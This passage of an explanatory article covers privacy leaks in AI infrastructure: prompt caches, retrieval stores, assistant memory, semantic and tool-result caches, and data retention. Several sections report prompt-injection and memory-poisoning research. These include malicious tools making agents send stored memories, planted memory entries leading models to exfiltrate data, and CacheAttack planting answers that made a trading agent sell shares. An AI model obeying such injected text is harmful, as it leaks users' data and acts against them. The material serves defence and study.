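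The provider's GPU does less work, so the provider can save electricity or use the idle time for its own jobs that never delay a customer. It can't use the time to serve customers faster, because they would then notice the cache hit. For customers, the arrangement can't be faster than separate caches.

It is also hard to build. The provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to allow for the slowest case. Under heavy load, it has to add this margin to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Sun and Xiao estimate that the added waiting would cancel out the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict the length of each step. The waiting would keep growing after that, though frequent hits would spread it over more savings.

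Small timing errors can also reveal a cache hit. GPUs briefly run faster after being idle, and a hit leaves them idle. In a small experiment that released results on a fixed timetable, a 2% margin left an attacker with an advantage of 0.55. A 5% margin hid the difference in the first run, but a repeat found leaks at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. The proof of zero leakage also assumes a single server, exact release times and answers that don't depend on which other requests share a step. vLLM 0.26 can't guarantee the last of these.

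### Who has to supply the salt

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, meaning a group of users or tasks within which leakage is acceptable. They think a provider that wants to share a cache more widely should offer this as an explicit choice, state what leaks, and not claim to hide cache hits.

In vLLM, a request can carry its salt in a field called `cache_salt`. The documentation's claim of protection "without compromising performance" is true only for reuse within a group that shares a salt. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, offers the same field on its hosted models.

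The server can't choose the groups, because it doesn't know who the users are. A commercial provider usually knows only which account sent a request. Ana and Ben's employer knows that she works in legal and he works in sales, so it has to decide whether they may share a cache and attach the right salt to each request. A gateway that sends many customers' requests under one credential has to do the same for each customer. The company also has to set the salt on its own servers, because if users could choose their own, Ben could send Ana's salt and match her entries. KVGov's keyed salts are impossible to guess.

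A developer whose provider doesn't accept salts can get a similar result by starting every prompt with a long random string that is different for each customer. Prompts from different customers then differ within the first few tokens. As with a salt, the string must stay secret, and the developer gives up all cache reuse between customers.

Sharing a cache among smaller groups saves less. With one salt per user, the paralegal's ten questions about a contract can still share its keys and values, but the server has to process the contract again when a colleague opens it. The company could also choose a new random salt for every task. Ana's next session could then not reuse the entries from her last one, so the speed of a reply would no longer reveal that she had sent the same text before. The old keys and values would stay in memory until the server needed the space. No new request could match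 them, but an administrator with access to the machine could still copy them.

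## What do databases of past interactions keep, and who can get it back out?

Ben could get words he has never seen from a retrieval store, if its search rules allow him access and he asks something close enough to what Ana wrote. A shared prompt cache could show him only that somebody had sent a text he already had.

### From a stored note to a prompt

When a firm loads its contracts into a store so that its AI assistant can answer questions about them, the software splits each contract into chunks, perhaps a few paragraphs long. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and the database saves the list with the chunk's text and metadata such as the file name, the date and the people allowed to read it. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested three embedding models, which produce lists of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers.

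A chunk's embedding depends only on the words in the chunk. If each lease's copy of the repairs clause were its own chunk, the two copies would have the same embedding, although their fingerprints differed, and only the metadata would show which lease each came from.

When someone asks a question, the software embeds it with the same model and searches for its nearest neighbours, the stored lists that point in most nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

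similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is a stored one. To get q · d, multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The software copies the text of the k highest-scoring chunks into the prompt before the model answers. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

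An assistant's notes about a person work the same way. Suppose the firm's assistant has saved three notes about Ana, and she asks, "How long should the board summary be?" To keep the sums short, each list below has three numbers, which stand loosely for deals, document style and family, though the numbers in real embeddings have no such labels. The question's list is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every list has length 1 as a vector, so the score is q · d, the dot product of the question's list and the note's list. For the first note, that is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.936.

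| Stored note | Its list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana likes one-page summaries | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.94 |
| Ana is working on the Halden merger | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.80 |
| Ana's daughter starts school in September | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |

With k set to 2, the software copies the two highest-scoring notes into the prompt. The model may answer that one page is enough for the board's summary of the Halden merger, though Ana didn't mention the merger. If she asked about parking, the software would still copy in two notes, however poorly they matched, unless the operator had set a minimum score.

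A prompt cache couldn't have changed Ana's answer like this. Zhoubian and colleagues point out that a store of this kind has independent ways to look up and update an entry, which a KV cache lacks.

A store also has no built-in expiry. Servers evict cached blocks to free memory, but a note's similarity score doesn't depend on its age. The note about one-page summaries would still score 0.94 in ten years, unless the operator sets a time limit or ranks old notes lower.

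### How notes get into the store

Staff fill some stores by uploading documents, while others grow as people use the assistant. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that AI agents (systems in which a model calls tools over several steps) commonly follow. The agent retrieves related memories, plans, acts by calling a tool or giving an answer, and then writes the input and its action to memory, sometimes after summarizing them. Tool results go through the same cycle as the user's messages, so a web page that the agent read for a user can end up in that user's long-term memory beside things they typed.

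ChatGPT saves short facts by calling an internal tool. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these entries, donated by 80 regular users who had requested their own data under European privacy law. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. That 96% may be a little too high, because the request phrases they list are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

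About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained the more sensitive kinds, most often health data. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used a model to sort the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time, so these shares are approximate. They found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had written.

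In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou compared what five commercial assistants stored about users in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as an income, an illness and a home address, and mentioned these details while using free accounts to ask for ordinary help. They then deleted the conversations but kept the saved memory. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared on the assistant's memory page or the assistant revealed it when asked. ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 details and Claude 26.

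Pasted text can also cause an assistant to save things. On other accounts, the researchers pasted emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. Claude began to save email addresses, phone numbers and legal names, which it had not saved when the researchers mentioned them in ordinary requests. People often paste in text by someone else, so an assistant may save something because of words the user didn't write.

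### What an embedding gives away

Some companies send only embeddings to an outside database service and keep the text themselves, assuming that a list of numbers reveals little. Early work gave some support for that assumption. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which retested a later method, Song and Raghunathan first recovered only the words of a text, without their order.

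Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that an attacker can recover short texts almost completely from their embeddings. One model guesses the text from its embedding. The software embeds that guess, and a second model compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess. These two steps repeat for up to 50 rounds. The attacker needs a copy of the embeddings, access to the embedding model that produced them, and time to train both models on their own texts. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model.

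The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. With the OpenAI model of the time, it recovered 61% at 32 tokens and 8% at about 81 tokens. Exact recovery gets harder with length because the embedding stays the same size while the text grows, but the longer reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap. In clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with patients' names replaced by invented ones, the method recovered 89% of full names and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly.

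Elaasar and Lopes repeated the attack on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one sentence. They counted a text as recovered if it matched the original apart from capital letters and spacing.

| Embedding model | Health questions and requests | General questions and requests | Wikipedia passages | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
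| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are lower than the 92% partly because the attack ran for only five rounds and used a simpler search, so an attacker who ran more rounds with a more thorough search would probably recover more. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and did not measure how often their models would guess the text without the embedding. That matters most for the health questions, because many may begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The health texts were also general questions, not patient records. Training against the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a small research group can afford.

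*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack that doesn't need to be trained separately for each embedding model. It recovers a text's key meaning, though not always its wording. Adding random noise to the embeddings may help defend against inversion. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise lowered search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, but they recommend noise only against naive attacks.

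An intruder who copies a whole retrieval store usually doesn't need to reconstruct text from its embeddings, a process called inversion, because the text is stored next to them. Inversion matters when the text is missing, for example at an outside service that receives only embeddings, or in a database whose owner erased the text but left the embeddings.

### Getting stored text by asking for it

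Most people can't copy the database, but they can ask the assistant questions. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed that retrieval systems can leak their private databases this way. The system adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, and the model may repeat them to whoever asked.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes the same problem in two agents that stored earlier requests as examples to learn from. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Both ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and each had 200 earlier requests in memory. The researchers sent each agent 30 prompts asking for the earlier requests it had retrieved.

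The researchers recovered 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The searches had retrieved only 55 and 27 different requests, so the agents disclosed nearly everything that reached their prompts. The attack was limited because different prompts kept retrieving the same records. The health agent originally ranked requests by similar spelling. When the researchers switched it to embeddings, the same number of prompts recovered 20 requests instead of 50. Retrieving more records per question increased the leak.

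In both agents, all users shared one memory. The researchers note that separate memories for each user would limit what an attacker could reach. If all the doctors in a clinic share one agent's memory, one doctor's question about a patient can become an example in another doctor's prompt, even if nobody is trying to extract it.

Ben could also test whether the store contains a document he already has. He might ask the assistant for the break fee in the Halden agreement, which is the sum a company pays if it pulls out of the deal. If the answer matches the unusual figure in his copy, the store probably contains the agreement. Testing a prompt cache would require the exact opening of Ana's prompt, but this test needs only one distinctive detail, and network delays don't affect the result. The test would fail if the assistant searched only documents that Ben was allowed to read.

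### Where separation between users breaks down

Commercial services generally keep users' memories separate. According to Gao and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, which sells memory software, tie each user's memories to an identifier and search only that user's entries. One user therefore can't retrieve another's notes, however they phrase their questions.

A company that builds its own assistant may keep everyone's notes in one index and remove results the user may not read only after the search. Suppose Ben has written two notes about board summaries, which score 0.97 and 0.95 against Ana's question. With k set to 2, the search returns only Ben's notes, and the filter discards both because Ana may not read them. The assistant then has no results, so it can't use Ana's stored preference for one-page summaries.

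Ana and Ben haven't read each other's notes, but Ben's notes have changed Ana's answer, so non-interference fails. If Ana notices that searches on certain subjects stop returning her notes, she can infer that a colleague is writing about those subjects. The system can prevent this by ranking only the notes Ana is allowed to read, or by keeping a separate index for each user.

The store's copy of file permissions can also go out of date. If Ben moves from the legal department to sales, the firm may revoke his access to the merger folder that day. But the chunks in the store still have the permissions the software copied when it loaded the files, so he can keep retrieving them until someone updates the metadata.

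Tools can leak a user's memories even when each user's memory is properly isolated. An agent booking a medical appointment might include a health condition from the user's memory in its request to the booking service. Gao and colleagues studied malicious tool providers that return text designed to make the agent look up more memories and send them. In simulations with agents built on GPT-5 mini, the tool obtained 80% of the stored records when it had unlimited opportunities, and 47% when users triggered it only 20 times. The identifier that separates users' memories worked as intended, because the agent was acting for the right user when it sent the data.

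Jarin and colleagues found a related leak in a live product. They connected Gemini to email and used prompts designed to make it reveal what it had saved. Gemini sent the requested detail to an outside address in 31.9% of attempts, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once. The researchers used their own accounts, so the result shows that the leak is possible, but not how often it happens to ordinary users.

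### When a planted note changes later answers

Anyone who can write to a store can influence the answers of people whose searches reach it. If Ben saves a note in a shared store saying that the board now wants ten-page summaries, a search for Ana's next question may return his note alongside her own or in place of it. Unless the software adds the author's name, the model can't reliably tell whose note is whose. Researchers use the term memory injection for deliberately planting notes to influence other people's answers.

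A private memory is also exposed, because agents save text from emails, web pages and tools. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports tests of whether models would save an attacker's address in memory and later send data to it. Of 18 models, 16 saved the address in every run. Seven of the 18, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sent data in at least nine of ten runs, and the other 11 did so less often.

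Saving the address did not always lead to a leak. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saved it in all ten runs but sent data in only one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent no data in 40 runs each, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. An operator who watched only the agent's actions might conclude that GPT-5 was nearly safe, but the planted entry would still be in the store if the operator later switched to a model more likely to act on it.

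### Why a deleted note can come back

Suppose Ana deletes the note about the Halden merger. The conversation where she mentioned the merger may still be in her chat history, and the assistant could use it to write the note again. An older summary may list the merger among her projects. If the store keeps whole exchanges, every saved answer that used the note contains it. Backups hold earlier versions of the database, and a prompt cache may keep a prompt that included the note for up to a day.

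The search index adds another copy. Large databases speed up searches by linking each embedding to its near neighbours, and removing one embedding can break links that searches for other notes rely on. Databases commonly mark the entry as deleted and leave the embedding in place until the software rebuilds that part of the index. Searches no longer return the note, but someone who copied the files could try to reconstruct it from its embedding.

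To delete the merger completely, the operator needs a record of which conversations each note and summary came from. The system could then delete a conversation along with everything derived from it, though it would have to rewrite a summary of ten conversations from the remaining nine.

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion from the user's side. They first deleted only the conversations and asked directly for every detail. They then deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours to allow for delays that providers acknowledge, and asked again. The table covers the accounts where the details had come up during ordinary requests. The two Replika figures marked "about" are derived from the averages in the paper.

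| Assistant | Details stored | Details on the memory page | Questions that revealed the detail, conversations deleted | Questions that revealed the detail, conversations and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Copilot | 40% | None | 25% | 24% |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | About 59% | 39% | About 26% | 13% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

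Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini, though less direct prompts still drew out some details from both. It made only a modest difference for ChatGPT and hardly any for Copilot. Lucky guesses might explain some of the remaining answers, such as household size, but they probably don't explain ChatGPT naming ulcerative colitis or the approval of a work visa.

Copilot's results were very different on the accounts where the researchers had pasted in documents, with deletion cutting the rate from 33% to 2%. A delay or a one-off failure might explain the difference better than a permanent flaw in Copilot's deletion. The study used two invented people and free accounts, and outside testing can't show which copy of a detail an assistant used.

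### The case for keeping information in a store

Some researchers see an explicit store as the safer place for personal information, because its operator can list, correct and erase the contents. Lin recommends building memory layers that people can audit, with a policy for each layer. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that an operator can update a retrieval database without retraining the model. To correct the note about Ana's summaries, the operator changes one entry and recomputes its embedding.

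Information in a model's weights has no separate entry that can be changed. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which says that correcting or erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining the model or deleting it. Zeng and colleagues found that adding retrieval can reduce how much of its training data a model leaks. A company therefore has good reason to keep customer information in a database instead of training its assistant on it.

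The memory page of a commercial assistant may show only part of what the assistant can use. In Jarin and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's page listed 40% of the details. Asking ChatGPT what it remembered produced 31%, and asking about each detail separately produced 71%. Copilot's reply to one prompt was that it did not have an invented person's date of birth, but its reply to a later prompt included the date. Across the five assistants, questions about individual details revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory pages.

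The firm that runs Ana's assistant is in a better position than a ChatGPT user, because its administrators can search the database directly. It could give Ana the same ability by building her memory page from the records the assistant searches, including summaries and saved exchanges. She could then see that the merger appears in three places and delete it from all three.

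## What do stored answers and cached tool results carry from one request to another?

When Ben's note about ten-page summaries appears in Ana's prompt, the model still processes it together with her question and may give it little weight. A semantic cache skips the model and sends a saved answer straight to the next person whose question looks similar. A tool-result cache does pass saved text through the model, but the model can't tell whether the text was fetched for someone else. A mistake in either cache can give Ben what Ana received, without him having to time a reply or guess her prompt.

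### Matching a new question to an old answer

GPTCache, an open-source program that Fu Bang presented in 2023, made semantic caches popular. It compares each new question with the stored ones by cosine similarity and returns the answer to the closest one if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the model runs, and GPTCache stores the new answer. A hit therefore avoids running the model at all, whereas a prompt cache hit skips only part of the prefill.

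Suppose a shopper asks the shoe shop's assistant, "Can I return boots I've worn once?" and the cache saves the answer, "Yes, within 30 days." Three other shoppers then ask questions. The scores below are invented.

| New question | Score | Is the saved answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Can I send back boots I've only worn one time? | 0.98 | Yes |
| Can I return sale boots I've worn once? | 0.96 | No, the shop doesn't take back sale items |
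| What's your policy on worn boots? | 0.91 | Yes |

With a similarity threshold of 0.90, all three shoppers get the saved answer, and one of them gets bad advice. At 0.95, the third question goes to the model, which costs money but doesn't fix the error, because the sale question still matches the saved answer. At 0.97, the sale question no longer matches and the error is gone, but the cache saves only one call out of three.

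Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that if a question that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that can reuse the stored answer, any threshold that accepts the valid match also accepts the invalid one. Such pairs are common, because adding a condition to a question can reverse its answer while barely changing its embedding.

The same question can need different answers for different people. If Ana asks the firm's assistant how many days of leave she has left, and the cache saves "You have 12 days left", Ben will get her balance when he types the same question. The two questions have a similarity score of 1, the highest possible, so no threshold can prevent this.

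### How often the saved answer is wrong

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed five streams of questions through GPTCache at three thresholds. The table shows the share of questions answered from the cache on three of the streams. Its last column shows the highest share of all questions answered wrongly in any run on any of the five streams, calculated from the paper's ratios of errors to a 0.5% limit.

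| Threshold | Chat prompts | Web searches | A mixture of data sets | Wrong answers, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the worst error rate, but it also halved the savings on chat prompts and cut those on web searches by almost two thirds. The chat figures make the cache look better than it is, because that stream contains paraphrases that a language model wrote for the benchmark. The errors may also be understated, because human reviewers judged matches among the search queries by a stricter standard than the one used for the benchmark's labels.

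Operators often choose lower thresholds than these. *MeanCache* (2024) found that GPTCache's suggested value of 0.7 was a poor choice and that the best value depends on the embedding model. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache on English chats from WildChat, a public collection. GPTCache reported hits on 22% of the questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 17.7% at 0.95, but a check by another model found that some of the matched questions needed different answers. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache on 10,000 synthetic prompts about items to buy. No prompt repeated an earlier one, and every hit was wrong. The test was built to be hard, but a shop whose customers all use the same phrasing for different products would come close to it.

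A more careful design sets a limit on errors and lets the software work out when to reuse an answer. Gaspar Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, do this separately for each stored answer. Whenever the model answers a question anyway, the software can compare the new answer with the stored one and learn whether reuse would have been safe. Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, pools this evidence across paraphrases. It also audits some of the hits it was about to serve by running the model on them. If it audits a share φ of those hits and finds A wrong answers, it estimates the number of wrong answers it has already sent out as

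A × (1 − φ) / φ

If Surplus audits 5% of hits and finds three errors, it estimates 3 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 57 errors among the unaudited hits. When the estimate exceeds the limit, Surplus reuses fewer answers.

With an error limit of 1%, vCache answered 16.4% of the chat prompts and 3.5% of the web searches from its cache, and Surplus answered 25.5% and 6.9%. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit, and vCache in 14. Reliable error control therefore loses well over half of what GPTCache saved at 0.97. A shop could instead have a second model check every match, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that the extra call uses up much of the time the cache was meant to save.

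A 1% limit on wrong answers still allows 10,000 of them a day on a service that handles a million questions a day. It also gives every error the same weight, whether the service tells a shopper the wrong returns policy or tells Ben how much leave Ana has.

### Questions written to collide

In a prompt cache, changing one token gives a block an unrelated fingerprint, but embeddings of similar text have to be close together, or paraphrases would never match. An attacker can exploit this. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called CacheAttack. The attacker writes a prompt containing a malicious instruction and adds a string of tokens at the end. A search program adjusts the string until the prompt's embedding is close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The cache saves the model's answer to the attacker's prompt and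 returns it to the next person who asks the ordinary question.

The researchers tried this on 50 ordinary questions from a public data set. With GPTCache, 86.9% of the questions matched a planted entry and 81.1% returned the injected content. The match rate was 80.6% on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure API Management, both of which offer semantic caching. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses. Strings tuned against one public model worked on a different one in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on how similar the models were.

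An answer planted in an agent's cache can include an action. In a staged demonstration, the researchers gave a trading agent a semantic cache and planted a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a second user asked about market news, the question matched the planted entry, the cache returned it as designed, and the agent placed the order in that user's account.

Salting separates users in a prompt cache, but it helps much less in a cache that matches questions by their embeddings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a secret five-token string to every question before embedding it, and the match rate fell by at most 21 percentage points, because an embedding that still matches after rephrasing also matches after a few tokens are added. Keeping a separate cache for each user does stop one user from planting answers for another, but it leads to fewer hits and many near-identical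 entries.

Two newer defences try to keep the cache shared. Zhang, Yao and colleagues observed that a planted question usually consists of a rewritten version of the target question plus something extra that produces the bad answer. Their software deletes parts of the stored question k and measures how much closer the remainder s comes to the new question q:

gain = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

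The software checks a match by deleting words from the stored request and measuring how much closer the embedding model then places it to the new one. For an honest paraphrase, this gain is normally around zero or negative, because cutting words moves the two requests further apart. Removing an attacker's extra text moves them closer. Deleting a harmless "please answer briefly" can also produce a gain, so the software rejects a match only if the deleted text also seems to have shaped the stored answer. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries while rejecting 5% of good matches.

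*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer instead. A small model writes about the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the software returns the saved answer only if it opens similarly. Almost no attacks succeeded, and the cache kept more than 90% of its legitimate hits. The method assumes that a bad answer reads differently from a good one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that a wrong answer in similar words can pass. Their example, the false claim that the Matterhorn is the tallest mountain in the Alps, differs from the right answer only in the name. "You have 12 days left" and "You have four days left" would be just as hard to tell apart.

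### What the key of a tool-result cache has to contain

Agents often repeat tool calls. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that over 40% of the tool calls in a data set of film recommendations were repeats. A web search typically takes 0.7 to 2 seconds and costs about half a cent, so reusing results is worthwhile.

ToolCaching first separates lookups from commands. It can reuse the result of a weather query, but if it reused the result of "send Mike this message", the agent would receive a confirmation for a message that was never sent. Saved results expire according to their type, after 60 seconds for live data, 300 for calculations and 3,600 for settled facts. A language model sorts the requests with nearly 90% accuracy, which seems low for a step that decides whether a payment or a message goes out.

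The cache finds a saved result by its key, which the software builds from the details of the call. The call may be a search, a page fetch, an ordinary function, or a request through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. The obvious key is the tool's name and its arguments, which works for a query about trains to Lyon because everyone should see the same timetable.

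A cache keyed on a function's name and arguments can give one employee another's leave balance. A function such as get_leave_balance() may take no arguments, because the personnel system identifies the employee from the login, which is sent separately. Every employee's call then has the same key. Ana's call fills the cache, and until the entry expires, every employee who asks gets her balance of 12 days. A fetched page can cause the same error if its address is the same for all employees but its contents depend on who has logged in.

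| Part of the key | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | The "Mergers" folder, page 2 | A request for page 2 returns page 1 |
| Identity | Ana's employee number | Ben receives Ana's leave balance |
| Permissions | The groups Ben belongs to now | Ben can still list the merger folder after he moves to sales |
| Time | An expiry time saved with the result | An evening traveller is offered the morning trains |

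The cache key needs separate entries for identity and permissions because a person's permissions can change. The software can include a version number that goes up with every change of access, or check access with the source system before each reuse. Checking each time is safer but adds a call.

ToolCaching records which users have made each request, but it uses this record to group people with similar interests and raise the hit rate. An operator who wanted to use ToolCaching for personal data would have to add an access check.

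### Copies that outlive their source

An expiry time limits how long one cache can keep an old result, but answers based on one cache are often stored in another, so the time limits can add up. Suppose the assistant fetches the shop's returns page and keeps the copy for an hour. Just before the hour is up, it uses the copy to answer a customer, and the semantic cache keeps that answer for a day. A shopper could then get the old policy up to 25 hours after the shop changed it.

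An assistant that searches the web can also return old copies of pages saved by the search engine. In February 2025, the Israeli security company Lasso (2025) announced that Microsoft's Copilot could return the contents of GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private. Lasso had found the problem with one of its own repositories. In its account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT confirmed that the repository existed but gave no data from it, while Copilot returned material from when it was public. Copilot could do this because Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had saved a copy.

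Learn Prompting's *Microsoft AI Copilot Exposing Code from Private GitHub Repositories* reports that Lasso counted 20,580 repositories and 16,290 organizations. It adds that people could no longer open Bing's cached pages, but Copilot still could. Microsoft told the researchers that the caching behaviour was "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*.

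Microsoft was right that all of this material had once been public and anyone could have copied it. But an owner who closes a repository usually expects that to end easy access, and some of these repositories may have contained passwords or keys. The safe response to publishing a password by mistake is to change it, since the owner can't know who has a copy.

### The ChatGPT incident of March 20, 2023

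The best-documented case of a cache giving people each other's data involved a cache of user information, not a semantic cache or a tool. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company kept this information in Redis so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached Redis through the open-source library redis-py, which kept a pool of open connections and used each one for many requests in turn.

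A shared connection returns replies in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. Usually the data was of the wrong type and the user saw an error. If the type matched, the server treated another user's data as belonging to the current user. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused a surge in cancelled requests.

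Some users saw the titles of another person's chats in their own history, and may also have seen the first message of another person's new conversation. The fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window: their name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Another subscriber could see these details by opening the subscription page during that window, and some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI did not say how many people's details reached someone else, but believed the number was very low. It took ChatGPT offline and worked with the library's maintainers to fix the fault.

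Nobody had attacked anything, and the people who saw the chat titles had only opened their own accounts, without timing a single reply.

Better keys would not have prevented this, because the servers had asked Redis for the right records. OpenAI added a second check that the data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. An operator can check tool results the same way by storing the owner's identity in each personal entry. This check doesn't work for a shared semantic cache, which is meant to give one customer's answer to another, so the operator has to decide before saving an answer whether it contains anything about the person who asked.

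## Can anyone check what a provider has kept or erased?

Ana's firm can search its own retrieval store and semantic cache for the merger agreement and delete every copy it finds. It can't search the model provider's servers, so there it has to rely on published rules, a contract and whatever it can detect from outside.

### Where the agreement may rest after the answer

The provider may still hold the agreement's keys and values in a prompt cache. If the firm used a feature such as saved conversations, the text is also in application state, OpenAI's term for the data a feature keeps so that it works later. The provider's abuse-monitoring logs may contain another copy. Backups may contain older versions of the logs and saved files, and any gateway or app between the firm and the provider can keep its own copies.

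OpenAI gave these periods for its API in November 2026:

| Where the text rests | By default | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours for encrypted tensors stored on the GPU machines | The same |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | No prompts or answers, with some exceptions |
| Answers from the Responses API, an interface for developers | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off | Not stored |
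| Saved conversations, uploaded files and OpenAI's retrieval stores | Until the customer deletes them | The same, if the customer uses these features |
| Data sent to outside tools | Whatever the tool's owner decides | The same |

OpenAI's summary table lists no application state for the Responses API, and the 30-day retention period appears only in the notes below it, so a developer who reads only the table could easily miss it.

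Deletion also takes time. OpenAI removes a retrieval store from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it. Delays like this are common, partly because companies usually let old backups expire on a schedule instead of deleting individual records from them.

### What "not stored" covers

OpenAI grants approved customers a setting called zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse-monitoring logs and turns off storage in the Responses API. These customers can still use features that have to store data. If the firm has the setting and uploads the agreement to an OpenAI retrieval store, the agreement stays there until someone deletes it.

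OpenAI also lists exceptions. It scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for staff to review. After warning a customer in writing, it can withdraw the setting for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read prompts that its software flags. Billing records and usage statistics don't count as customer content, so OpenAI could still have a record that the firm sent a long prompt on a given morning.

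Anthropic says that when prompt caching is used under zero data retention, prompts and answers "are not stored", but that the KV cache and the fingerprints stay in memory for the cache's lifetime and it deletes them promptly afterwards. Both statements can be true only if "stored" refers to the text. Since a provider can work out a prompt from its keys and values, Anthropic holds something equivalent to the agreement for five minutes or an hour after each use.

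The distinction still has some value, because data in memory disappears when the machine loses power and employees can't browse it as they could a log. But the promise excludes some of Anthropic's models, which the company calls Covered Models and which have their own retention requirements. Customers of Anthropic's Managed Agents service also can't keep a prompt out of the cache, because caching is always on.

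"Deleted" is ambiguous as well, because an expired entry's numbers may stay in memory after new requests can no longer match them.

A zero-retention agreement binds only the company that signed it, so an app's developer may still keep its own logs of everything users type. In 2025, Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reported that Vyro AI, a company with several popular AI apps, had left 116 GB of live logs on an open server. The logs included users' prompts and the tokens that kept people logged in, which an intruder could have used to take over accounts. The server held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but it may have been open for months, so someone who copied it repeatedly could have built up a much longer record.

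### When a court forbids deletion

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and API customers without zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

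OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. If Ana had deleted a chat from a personal account that summer, it would have disappeared from her history as usual, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system for the lawsuit.

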